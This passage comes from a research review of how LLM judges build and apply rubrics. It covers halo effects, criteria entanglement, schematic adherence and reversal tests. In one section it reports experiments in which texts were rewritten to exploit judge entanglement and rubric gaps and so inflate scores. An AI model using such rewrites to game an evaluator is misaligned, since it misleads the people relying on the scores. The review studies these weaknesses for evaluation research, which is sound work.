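In steps 3 and 4, the instructions tell the model to skip points that are vague, purely stylistic, irrelevant to the task or already covered. They also discourage criteria that a correct answer could fail just for taking a different approach. These rules would probably exclude a dimension such as engagement, so Rubricon's results mainly support adding specific, factual criteria.

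In one test question, someone in rural Nigeria asked whether the anaesthetic lidocaine was available locally. Step 3 added a criterion that the answer distinguish creams sold in pharmacies from injections that only a trained person should give. GPT-5.2's answer explained when each form is appropriate. Gemini 3 Flash's answer left this out and scored well below GPT-5.2's on the physicians' criteria.

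In another case, an added criterion did harm. The user described a friend struggling to breathe after eating peanuts, and Step 1 added a criterion against stating with certainty that this was anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described it as anaphylaxis, while Gemini 2.5 Flash described it as possible anaphylaxis. Gemini's answer ranked higher under the added criteria, but Claude's ranked higher under the physicians' rubric, which had no criterion about diagnostic certainty. Rubricon later removed the added criterion in its pruning stage.

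#### Which additions helped?

To measure the effect of each step, Tkachenko and colleagues had eight models answer every task. GPT-5 mini scored the answers with the generated rubric and with a rubric written by human experts. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Stage | Correlation | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
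| 1. Criteria from other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| 2. Requirements in the task | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| 3. Defects in a weak answer | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| 4. Omissions in a good answer | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Steps 1 and 2 added about four criteria per rubric without improving the average correlation, while steps 3 and 4 added about six and raised it by 0.033. This is the best evidence here that an LLM can find useful criteria without human labels, and it fits the argument that some qualities show only in the answers. The gain was about 0.07 on PRBench, a set of finance and law tasks, but only about 0.01 on ACE, a set of everyday consumer tasks.

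The method adds a criterion for a flaw, such as a bug, only if the reviewer notices it. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which improves rubrics by comparing them on synthetic pairs of answers, notes that an LLM may misjudge answers it can't verify, such as complex code.

After a second round of adding and pruning, the correlation was 0.52 on PRBench, 0.42 on ProfBench (finance, consulting and physics), and 0.39 on both ACE and HealthBench. The average was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method.

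Rubricon was not clearly better at predicting human preferences than an AI agent with no restrictions on how it built its rubric. Their accuracies on RubricBench were 59.8% and 59.3%, each with a standard error of 1.9 points. Leaving out pairs whose scores differed by 0.10 or less removed about half of Rubricon's comparisons. Judges using RubricBench's human rubrics did much better, even though they had to decide every pair. Tkachenko and colleagues didn't report accuracy before and after adding criteria, so it's unclear whether the new criteria improved it.

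#### More criteria or better ones?

Tkachenko and colleagues also combined the criteria from all five drafts into one rubric of about 103 criteria. Its average correlation was 0.402, compared with 0.364 for the selected draft. The merged rubric kept its duplicates, so a requirement found in several drafts counted several times. The gain may therefore come from averaging five attempts rather than from having more criteria, much as voting produced most of the gain in the Branch-Solve-Merge experiment. Rubricon's final rubrics did better than the merged rubric with only 32 criteria on average.

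### Do sample answers help?

Many rubric-writing systems show the model some answers first. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) introduces a method for splitting broad criteria into narrower ones, and its prompt includes the answers that the judge will later score. If sample answers explain the gains, we shouldn't expect the same improvement from a judge that adds dimensions based on the question alone.

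Tkachenko and colleagues gave QSRG, a model trained to write rubrics, either the question alone or the question with extra material. The figures are again correlations with expert rubrics.

| Benchmark | Extra material | Question only | With extra material |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Sample answers | 0.225 | 0.301 |
| ProfBench | Sample answers | 0.361 | 0.267 |
| PRBench | Sample answers and expert reasoning | 0.226 | 0.353 |
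| HealthBench | Sample answers and a human answer | 0.172 | 0.279 |

The two largest gains came on the benchmarks where the model also received expert-written material. With sample answers alone, the correlation rose on ACE and fell on ProfBench, though the ProfBench estimate is noisy because it had only 28 tasks. On RubricBench, sample answers alone barely changed preference accuracy (52.9% without them, 52.4% with them).

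Just showing a model some answers therefore doesn't reliably produce better criteria. Rubricon's third and fourth steps may work better because they search for faults the current rubric would miss, while QSRG infers criteria from the samples without a targeted search.

### Can a judge improve a human rubric?

Rubricon and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* both build a rubric from scratch. Neither paper tested whether adding a model's criteria to a good human rubric made the judge agree better with people. Tkachenko and colleagues note that Rubricon could start from a human rubric, but their experiments began with generated drafts.

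*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compared human-written rubrics with criteria that a model had drawn from pairs of answers. The model often added criteria for evidence, reproducible methods and practical advice. One new criterion penalised answers for listing too much, which is an easy way to satisfy a checklist without being useful. A human rubric could plausibly miss these things, but the comparison doesn't measure how much each criterion improved the scores.

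Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review and improve the rubrics that methods like theirs generate, which they expect to take much less time than writing rubrics from scratch. EvalGen's users worked in much the same way. Eight of the nine were pleased with the criteria GPT-4 suggested, but they still deleted some and usually added one or two of their own.

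## Whether an added dimension measures anything new

A person who reviews a judge's proposed criteria can't tell from new wording alone whether the scores will add information. If a judge adds engagement as a dimension but gives every text the same score for engagement as for coherence, the engagement scores add no information. One possible cause is the halo effect, in which the judge's overall impression of a text influences every score.

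The other possible cause is that good texts tend to be good in several ways. A student who understands a topic will usually give a more complete answer and explain it better, so the two scores should rise together. The two causes have different effects on texts with mixed qualities, such as a fluent summary that gets the facts wrong. A judge without a halo effect will score that summary high for fluency and low for consistency, while a judge with a strong halo effect will give it similar scores for both. Yet a separate dimension is most useful for these mixed texts.

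### How do researchers detect overlap?

The simplest check is the correlation between two dimensions across many texts, but this can miss some overlap. Suppose clarity and originality are unrelated and equally variable, and a judge's engagement score is always the average of the two. Engagement then has a correlation of only 0.71 with each, but anyone who knows both scores can calculate it exactly. The variance inflation factor (VIF) catches this:

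VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in one dimension that the other dimensions can predict. If they predict none of it, the VIF is 1. A common limit is 5, at which the other dimensions predict 80% of the variation. At a VIF of 45, they predict about 98%.

Factor analysis estimates a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could explain all the correlations among the dimensions. A dimension's loading on a factor measures how closely the dimension follows that factor. If accuracy and completeness follow one factor while clarity and engagement follow another, the four dimensions measure two things, but if all four follow the same factor, they measure roughly one.

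None of these checks can show whether the overlap comes from the judge or from the texts. To find out, researchers can compare the correlations among the judge's scores with those among human scores for the same texts, or deliberately worsen one quality of a text and see which scores fall.

### Eighteen ways to damage a text

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG stands for natural language generation), Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score the SummEval summaries on four dimensions. Most of the correlations between its scores for different dimensions were significantly higher than those between the experts' scores. Its scores for one dimension could even match the experts' scores for a different dimension better than their scores for the same one. GPT-4 agreed better with the experts overall, with an average correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.52 for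 GPT-3.5, but seemed to mix up the dimensions even more.

Part of this gap could come from noise in the human ratings, because noise lowers correlations. Suppose two qualities have a true correlation of 0.6. If 30% of the variation in each set of ratings is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.42. If 5% is noise, it will be 0.57. Hu and colleagues averaged 20 outputs for each model score, which removes much of the random noise, so the model's correlations might have been somewhat higher even without a halo effect.

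The second test avoids this problem. The team took 1,000 good texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables) and made 18 damaged versions of each. Each type of damage was meant to lower one quality:

- Fluency: repetition, awkward passive voice or inverted word order.
- Grammaticality: wrong verb forms, swapped words or spelling mistakes.
- Informativeness: shortening the text, using vaguer words or deleting a sentence.
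- Non-contradiction: naming the wrong thing, contradicting a fact or adding a "not".
- Coherence: wrong connectives or reordered sentences.
- Simplicity: uncommon phrases or complicated sentences.
- Non-hallucination: unsupported details within a sentence or in an extra sentence at the end.

Broader dimensions should fall too. Spelling mistakes, for example, should lower grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality, but not coherence or simplicity.

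The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell for four types of damage, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Damage | Meant to lower | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Reordered sentences | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Uncommon phrases | Simplicity | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
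| Contradicted facts | Non-contradiction | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 |

The last row is the clearest sign of a halo effect. One original text described a man called Josh who wanted a tablet and had heard that other brands were better than Apple. The damaged version called Apple the best brand. Its grammar was still fine, but this kind of damage lowered grammaticality scores by 2.78 points on average. The judge also missed damage to coherence, since reordering a text's sentences barely changed its coherence score.

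GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at keeping the others unchanged, especially after grammar mistakes and contradictions. When "not" was added to the text, GPT-4 lowered its score for overall quality by 1.93 points, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5. A judge that notices more errors may also lower more unrelated scores because of them.

Better instructions didn't solve the problem. GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same under five definitions of each dimension, from a bare name to a detailed scale, and the unwanted drops remained even with no definition. Telling the judge to use only the given criterion brought small, unstable improvements. But shorter definitions made the scores for different dimensions more alike, so an added dimension with only a name, such as "clarity", may be especially likely to overlap with the rest.

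People seem to separate these qualities better. Forty annotators compared original texts with damaged versions, and when they were given the most detailed definitions, their collective judgment matched the expected effects in 94% of cases. However, the check used only four original texts, and the annotators, like GPT-3.5, tended to overlook repetition.

A developer could test an added dimension the same way, since the method doesn't require human scores for it. If a judge adds engagement, the developer can make texts duller without changing their facts or grammar, and check that engagement scores fall while accuracy scores don't. Making a change that affects only engagement is hard, though. Hu and colleagues left out highly subjective qualities such as interestingness, so their results don't show how well judges separate those qualities from others.

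### The student-answer study

Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can also produce sub-scores that overlap almost completely. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) analysed 3,041 answers that 79 computer science students at a Spanish university gave to 50 open questions. An instructor had graded each answer from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had also graded each answer, given the question and an ideal answer.

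Each model gave separate scores for coverage and accuracy, justification and reasoning, and terminology and clarity. It also judged whether the student could apply the idea elsewhere, but Zhao and colleagues left this judgment out of their regression because it was only yes/no.

The models' total scores correlated fairly well with the instructor's grades (0.79 to 0.82). On average, Qwen graded 1.28 points above the instructor and DeepSeek 0.55 points below, while Gemini's grades were almost the same as the instructor's. The sub-scores correlated even more strongly with one another (0.82 to 0.99).

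Zhao and colleagues then used the three sub-scores to predict the instructor's grade. In the table, each coefficient shows how the predicted grade changes as that sub-score rises and the other two stay the same. The VIF is in brackets.

| Dimension | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and accuracy | 1.08 (15.1) | 0.75 (44.6) | 0.61 (17.3) |
| Justification and reasoning | 0.18 (14.1) | 0.38 (41.1) | 0.31 (14.6) |
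| Terminology and clarity | −0.12 (3.4) | 0.02 (4.4) | 0.16 (7.1) |

For Qwen, the other two scores predict about 98% of the variation in coverage and accuracy, so scoring reasoning separately added almost no information beyond the coverage score.

The terminology and clarity dimension had the lowest VIFs, so it was the most distinct of the three. But its coefficient was slightly negative for DeepSeek, about zero for Qwen and slightly positive for Gemini. The negative coefficient reflects only the small part of DeepSeek's score that the other two dimensions don't share. Answers that DeepSeek scored higher on this dimension still tended to get higher grades from the instructor, with a correlation of 0.65.

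The extra dimensions also did little to improve predictions of the instructor's grade. The sub-score for coverage and accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.80 with that grade, so it explained about 61% to 64% of the variation. All three sub-scores together also explained 61% to 64%, so a teacher who wanted only a good estimate of the grade could have asked for one score.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the three sub-scores mostly measure a single thing. The data fit that conclusion but don't prove a halo effect. The instructor gave only an overall grade, so there are no correlations between human sub-scores for comparison. Some of the overlap is also probably real, because the answers averaged only about 540 characters, which leaves little room for an answer to be complete but badly reasoned.

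In written feedback, the models pointed out misconceptions less often than the instructor did, in 5% to 7% of comments compared with 15%. For answers graded 0 to 2, the instructor's rate rose to 31.5%, while the models' stayed at 5% to 7%. The models also praised about half of these weak answers, compared with 23% for the instructor. A dimension for misconceptions might therefore measure something new, but only if the judge could recognise them. These percentages are rough because the researchers classified comments by searching for words such as "incorrect", and the instructor's comments were about twice as long as the models'.

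### Criteria entanglement and evidence against it

Zhao and colleagues link their result to criteria entanglement, a judge's tendency to give similar scores to different criteria on the same rubric. The term comes from *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues tested it by having a model rewrite texts to exploit this tendency without changing their basic meaning, then counting how often a judge's score rose by a set amount.

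In creative writing, 19% to 38% of the rewritten texts gained at least half a point, depending on the judge, compared with 4% to 19% of the unaltered texts. The increase was largest for the two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. This evidence is indirect, because some rewrites may have improved the text and Li and colleagues didn't compare the judges' sub-scores with human ones. It still suggests that reasoning before scoring doesn't remove the problem.

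The same experiments also support adding dimensions in some cases. Li and colleagues found that judges working from a rubric tend to overlook qualities the rubric doesn't mention. Rewrites that exploited such gaps in the creative-writing rubric raised the score in 15% to 29% of cases. A rubric can therefore have overlapping dimensions and still leave something out. An added dimension is more likely to help if it fills one of those gaps than if it renames a quality the rubric already covers.

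The other paper that Zhao and colleagues cite, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), gives weaker support for a halo effect. It compared models with human graders on three collections of essays. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.60 on the collection with one overall score, 0.41 on the one with three dimensions and 0.32 on the one with six. But the essays came from different groups of students and were scored on different scales, so the number of dimensions may not explain the drop.

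Kucia and colleagues also found that models often graded grammar and spelling conventions more harshly than people did, so the models didn't just give each essay the same score on every dimension. But this doesn't show that they could tell which essays had unusually good or bad grammar, since taking a point off every grammar score leaves all the correlations unchanged.

Some dimensions do seem to measure different things. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, used a panel of four judges to score responses for both sycophancy and refusal of the request. A judge's refusal score could explain at most 35% to 56% of the variation in its own sycophancy score. Some of the remainder is noise, because about a third of the variation in the votes came from differences between judges and between repeated runs. Even so, the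 two scores overlapped far less than those in the student-answer study. Refusal and sycophancy are also easier to tell apart than good coverage and good reasoning, so the choice of dimensions probably matters as much as the choice of judge.

### Does the judge use its own sub-scores?

An added dimension could be distinct and still not affect the judge's overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure for this called schematic adherence, the share of the variation in a judge's verdicts that its own sub-scores can explain. The regression check in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* uses the same measure.

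The researchers used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict in the same reply. The prompt told it not to use any other criteria. Feuer and colleagues predicted the verdicts from the five sub-scores in two ways:

1. A linear model gives each dimension one fixed weight.
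2. A polynomial model also includes squared scores and products of two scores. This covers cases where, for example, style counts for more when the answer is correct.

Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
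| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

The polynomial model added only 0.02 to 0.04 to each figure, so most of the unexplained variation doesn't come from simple interactions between dimensions.

Feuer and colleagues interpret low adherence as a sign that judges don't follow the rubric, but there are less worrying explanations. The prompt told the judge to decide how much each dimension should count for each question, but the regression used the same weights for all questions. A judge that sensibly gave more weight to correctness on a maths question and to style on a poem would lose some adherence. DeepSeek's low figures may also have a technical cause, since 13% to 17% of its replies in two of the settings without reasoning did not yield readable scores.

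High adherence doesn't prove that the dimensions are distinct, either. A judge with a complete halo effect would give every dimension and the verdict the same score, and so would have perfect adherence. Developers therefore need to check for overlap separately. In this experiment, the rank correlations between most pairs of dimensions were above 0.93, and the five dimensions reduced to far fewer factors in a factor analysis.

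Conciseness was the main exception. The judges scored it fairly independently of the other dimensions, but it had little effect on their verdicts. Adding a dimension like this may change almost nothing if a developer uses only the final verdict.

Many of the individual verdicts had little to do with the sub-scores, but a leaderboard can hide this. When Feuer and colleagues converted the comparisons into Elo ratings, which rank models by wins and losses, the sub-scores explained 99.8% of the variation in the ratings.

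### Does it help to score each dimension separately?

The halo effect can persist even when the judge scores each dimension in a separate call. Hu and colleagues put only one criterion in each prompt, and GPT-3.5 still lowered its grammar score for a factual contradiction. The judge can form an overall impression from the text without seeing the other criteria.

Scoring each dimension in a separate call may still reduce entanglement. Li and colleagues found weaker entanglement in role-playing tasks and attribute this to scoring each dimension independently. They also had a judge look for faults in role-play dialogues, which contained up to 20 distinct faults each. When the judge checked all the dimensions together, it never found more than about 15. Checking one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judge then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. A judge that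 has to comment on an added dimension may therefore report a problem that doesn't exist.

Feuer and colleagues scored correctness, conciseness and style separately and found that the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The extra judge calls would have made little difference to someone who only wanted to know which model was best.

The research organisation RAND compared separate calls with other methods in Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. It tested five ways to grade open-ended answers:

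- Single rubric: the judge applies the whole rubric in one call.
- List of items: the judge checks each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the passes.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- Prompt optimization: software called DSPy adjusts the prompt using artificial examples.

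The researchers tried the list-of-items method on two biology benchmarks. BioTAQ has 48 written answers, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items. TwistDNA has records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table gives the average error compared with expert grades, as a fraction of the scale.

| Judge | BioTAQ, one call | BioTAQ, separate calls | TwistDNA, one call | TwistDNA, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
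| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |

On BioTAQ, separate calls helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. On TwistDNA, they increased the error for all five. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt, while larger ones can handle them. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of a general benefit.

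Splitting the rubric into criteria and subcriteria worked even worse. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, it raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.235. Dev and colleagues recommend using the single rubric by default.

RAND's comparison measured accuracy, not overlap, so it can't show whether separate calls made the scores more distinct. Its items were also specific points that an answer either contained or didn't. A separate call may help more with a vague dimension such as clarity, where an overall impression can influence the score more. In the Branch-Solve-Merge experiment, which used broad dimensions like clarity, separate calls did improve agreement with people, though repeating an overall judgment produced most of the same gain.

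## Whether judges and people mean the same by "engagement" or "clarity"

An LLM judge's engagement score can measure something no other dimension covers and still not match what readers mean by engagement. The judge might give a high score to a summary of a medical trial because it opens in a lively way, while a doctor might prefer one that gives the result in the first sentence. Adding engagement to the rubric would then move the total score away from what the doctor wants.

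Siro and colleagues come closest to testing this in GER-Eval, the experiment in which models wrote their own rubrics.

### The GER-Eval experiment

Five models took part: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. They worked with 50 examples from each of four datasets that already had human scores:

- USR contains replies in open-ended conversations. People rated whether each reply was understandable, natural, engaging, in keeping with the conversation and based on the facts provided, and also gave an overall score.
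- HelpSteer2 contains chatbot replies to user requests, with human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
- SumPubMed and SummEval contain the biomedical and news summaries described earlier.

GPT-4o compared the generated criteria with the human ones and counted a match when a generated criterion substantially covered a human one. The shares below are averages over the five models, with and without examples in the prompt.

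| Dataset | Criteria per rubric | Share matching a human criterion |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 5–8 | 88% |
| USR | 5–7 | 86% |
| SumPubMed | 5–7 | 68% |
| SummEval | 5–7 | 55% |

These shares are much higher than on RubricBench, where only 24% to 46% of generated criteria had a match. Matching was easier here because both lists consisted of broad dimensions rather than requirements specific to one question. GPT-4o had also written some of the criteria it was matching.

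The models used engagement 29 times across all the rubrics and clarity 27 times. Only relevance, coherence and accuracy were more common than engagement. But even when a model and a person describe a dimension the same way, they may give the same text different scores.

### Do different models agree on engagement and clarity?

Siro and colleagues also had the models score texts with rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama had written. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the models' scores and includes relevance for comparison. A dash means the rubric didn't contain that dimension.

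| Dimension | Author of the rubric | Conversations (USR) | Biomedical summaries (SumPubMed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Engagement | Llama | 0.79 | – |
| Clarity | GPT-4o | – | 0.04 |
| Clarity | Llama | – | −0.02 |
| Relevance | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Relevance | Llama | 0.73 | 0.03 |

The models' ratings agreed fairly well on the engagement of conversational replies, but hardly at all on the engagement or clarity of biomedical summaries. So a developer who has tested an engagement dimension on chatbot replies can't assume it will work on summaries.

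The words may not be the problem, though. The models agreed poorly on almost every dimension of the biomedical summaries, including accuracy (0.16 with GPT-4o's rubric and 0.07 with Llama's). They did no better with the human rubric, where the ICC ranged from −0.01 to 0.31. Siro and colleagues think the models lacked the specialist knowledge to judge these texts. The summaries may also have been similar in quality, which would lower the ICC because there would be few real differences to detect.

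### Does consistency mean the scores are right?

A good measure must be consistent, but consistency doesn't make it valid. If five judges all give high engagement scores to replies with exclamation marks, they will agree with one another and give the same scores next week, but their scores will be useless to anyone who dislikes exclamation marks.

Several GER-Eval results compare a judge only with itself. Each model scored the same texts twice with the same rubric, once with example scores in the prompt and once without. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.71 on average when the model used its own rubric and 0.76 when it used the human one. Siro and colleagues conclude that models interpret their own criteria better than human ones, but these averages don't support that.

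All the comparisons with human scores use the human rubrics. On USR, the models' scores for "engaging" had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 to 0.48 with people's scores. The human criteria closest to clarity are "understandable" on USR, with a correlation of 0.33 to 0.73, and readability on SumPubMed, with a correlation of −0.14 to 0.20.

The paper also reports higher correlations for whole datasets, such as 0.77 to 0.82 for USR, which seem to come from pooling the dimensions. Its main text reports correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 for HelpSteer2, but the table shows 0.31 to 0.65.

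Siro and colleagues don't report, even in their appendix, how the engagement scores from a model's own rubric compare with the human scores for the same replies. The comparison is possible on USR, because people rated how engaging the replies were, and both GPT-4o and Llama wrote an engagement criterion for them. It would be easy to run, and it would show whether a judge's engagement scores are closer to people's when it uses its own criterion than when it uses the human one.

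LLMs can agree with each other much more than they agree with people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, pairs of LLMs agreed on their labels with a kappa of about 0.6, around three times the level found in comparisons with human readers. The LLMs still agreed with the study's expert about as well as another person did, because the human readers disagreed so much among themselves.

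### Do fuller definitions help?

If judges and people mean different things by a word, the obvious remedy is to define it. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested this on eight datasets with 34 human-rated criteria. Their judges received one of three prompts:

1. A request to rate the quality of the text, with no criterion.
2. The name of a criterion, such as "logicality".
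3. The name, a definition and a description of each score.

They also tried perplexity, which doesn't require prompting a model for a score. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so predictable text has low perplexity. If perplexity matches human ratings better than the judge's score does, asking the judge for a score has added little.

The table shows the Pearson correlation with human ratings. The first two rows are averages over all criteria, and the other rows are averages over several models.

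| | Perplexity | Quality only | Name only | Full definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Stories (Hanna) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Stories (TheNextChapter) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Conversations (TopicalChat) | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Readability | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

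GPT-4 Turbo did almost as well with only a criterion's name as with its full definition. Definitions helped most with criteria related to engagement, such as empathy and surprise in stories. This makes sense because a model's training data probably includes many texts described as fluent but offers less basis for judging how surprising a story is. Still, GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings on the engagement criteria was only 0.32. Definitions made no difference on the conversations, whose criteria include engagement.

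The readability result is a bigger problem for adding clarity as a dimension. Giving judges a full definition of readability instead of just the name raised their correlation with human ratings by only 0.01, while perplexity did far better than any prompt. People's ratings seem to have followed how predictable the text was more closely than the judges' idea of readability. However, the sample may be small. Perplexity had a correlation of exactly 1.00 with human ratings of harmlessness from the same study, which would be surprising with more than a handful of texts.

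Hu and colleagues also found that definitions made little difference. Judges may rely on the associations they already have with a word and make little use of its definition.

### Does the judge follow the meaning of the criterion?

One way to test whether a judge uses a criterion is to reverse it. An answer that meets "tells the user to see a doctor" can't also meet "doesn't tell the user to see a doctor", so the judge's verdict should change.

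Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran this test on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench. Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers, another model wrote the reversed criteria, and Qwen2.5 7B was the judge. The judge changed its verdict as it should have in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. In almost all the failures, the judge marked the answer as meeting neither the criterion nor its reverse, which happened in 82.4% of all cases for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama.

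Some of those verdicts may have been correct. For example, an answer that gives no dose fails both "recommends a low starting dose" and its reverse, "recommends a high starting dose". Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversed criteria by hand, but only to confirm that the meaning was reversed.

A second test avoids this problem by keeping the criterion the same and changing the answer. A model wrote one answer to meet the criterion and another to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in 37.7% of 493 pairs, and did the opposite in 17.8%. Some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers checked these by hand too. A judge this unreliable on specific medical criteria is unlikely to be more reliable when it scores "engagement".

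Qwen2.5 7B is a small model by current standards, and newer judges appear to follow rubrics more closely. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested seven judges by reversing the scale instead of the criterion, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They converted the scores back and compared them with scores from the original prompt. They also ran the original prompt twice, because judges don't always repeat their scores.

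On SummEval, GPT-5.4 gave the same score 86% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 82% when the scale was reversed. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 90% to 65%, so it often seemed to choose a number regardless of what the number meant. Reversing the scale is an easier test than reversing the criterion, because a judge can pass it and still apply the wrong definition of "coherence".

Reversing the scale hurt coherence or relevance most and consistency least for six of the seven judges. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge can check consistency against the source article but has to make up its own standard for coherence. Clarity and engagement seem closer to coherence, since neither can be checked against a source. This explanation is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't fit Kim and colleagues' results on another benchmark, where safety was one of the most affected qualities even though its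 criteria were fairly explicit.

### Do judges agree with people more on objective criteria?

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, asked machine learning experts to compare research plans that a model wrote before and after extra training. Three experts compared each pair on several criteria, and three LLM judges did the same. For "clear to execute", the instructions were to pick the plan that made it clearer what to do, how and why, a reasonable definition of clarity for this task.

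The table compares each judge with the majority of the experts.

| Criterion | GPT-5 agreement | GPT-5 kappa | Gemini 2.5 Pro kappa | Claude Sonnet 4 kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses requirements | 83.6% | 0.33 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Soundness | 80.5% | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Clear to execute | 65.8% | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Feasibility | 70.9% | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Predicted outcomes | 78.6% | 0.41 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

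Goel and colleagues conclude that agreement is generally higher on objective criteria, such as whether a plan addresses the requirements, than on subjective ones, such as clarity. The raw agreement percentages support this, but GPT-5's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is the same for both, and Claude's is higher for clarity.

The gap in raw agreement comes largely from how often the trained model won. The experts preferred its plans 77% of the time on requirements and 44% of the time on clarity, so a judge that always chose the trained model would agree with them at those rates without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this. With only 100 research goals, the estimates are too rough to rank the criteria.

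The choice of statistic also affects how much people appear to agree with each other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts rated criticisms from reviews of scientific papers. Pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct and 60% of the time on how significant it was, but kappa was about the same for both, at 0.28 and 0.31. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. Anyone claiming that judges handle objective criteria better should therefore report more than one measure of agreement.

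Judges and people can also agree on what a criterion means but disagree about how much is enough to meet it. Goel and colleagues had experts and LLM judges mark whether each plan satisfied specific rubric items. Each LLM judge agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' "fail" verdicts but only 22% to 49% of their "pass" verdicts. The experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, while the judges were much stricter.

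#### Essential and minor criteria

A judge that adds dimensions will often add minor ones, so it matters whether these are harder to score consistently. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges on 931 yes/no criteria for AI-written research reports. Researchers had marked each criterion as core, supporting or nice to have. The two judges agreed most on the supporting criteria (kappa 0.57), followed by the core ones (0.53), and slightly less on the minor, nice-to-have ones (0.48).

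The type of criterion made a bigger difference. The judges disagreed 28% of the time on criteria that required critical analysis, such as assessing a method's limitations, compared with about 14% on those that required depth or detail. Criteria with a number in them had the most disagreement (37%), though there were only 30 such judgments, so even criteria that are easy to check don't guarantee agreement. In three-quarters of all the disagreements, Gemini passed the report and Claude failed it, which again looks like a difference in strictness. The comparison included no human verdicts, so it can't show which judge was closer to what people would say.

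### What does a usable definition contain?

Rao and Callison-Burch take three principles from research on educational testing. A criterion should cover one property, describe each score by what a rater can observe, and measure the quality it is supposed to.

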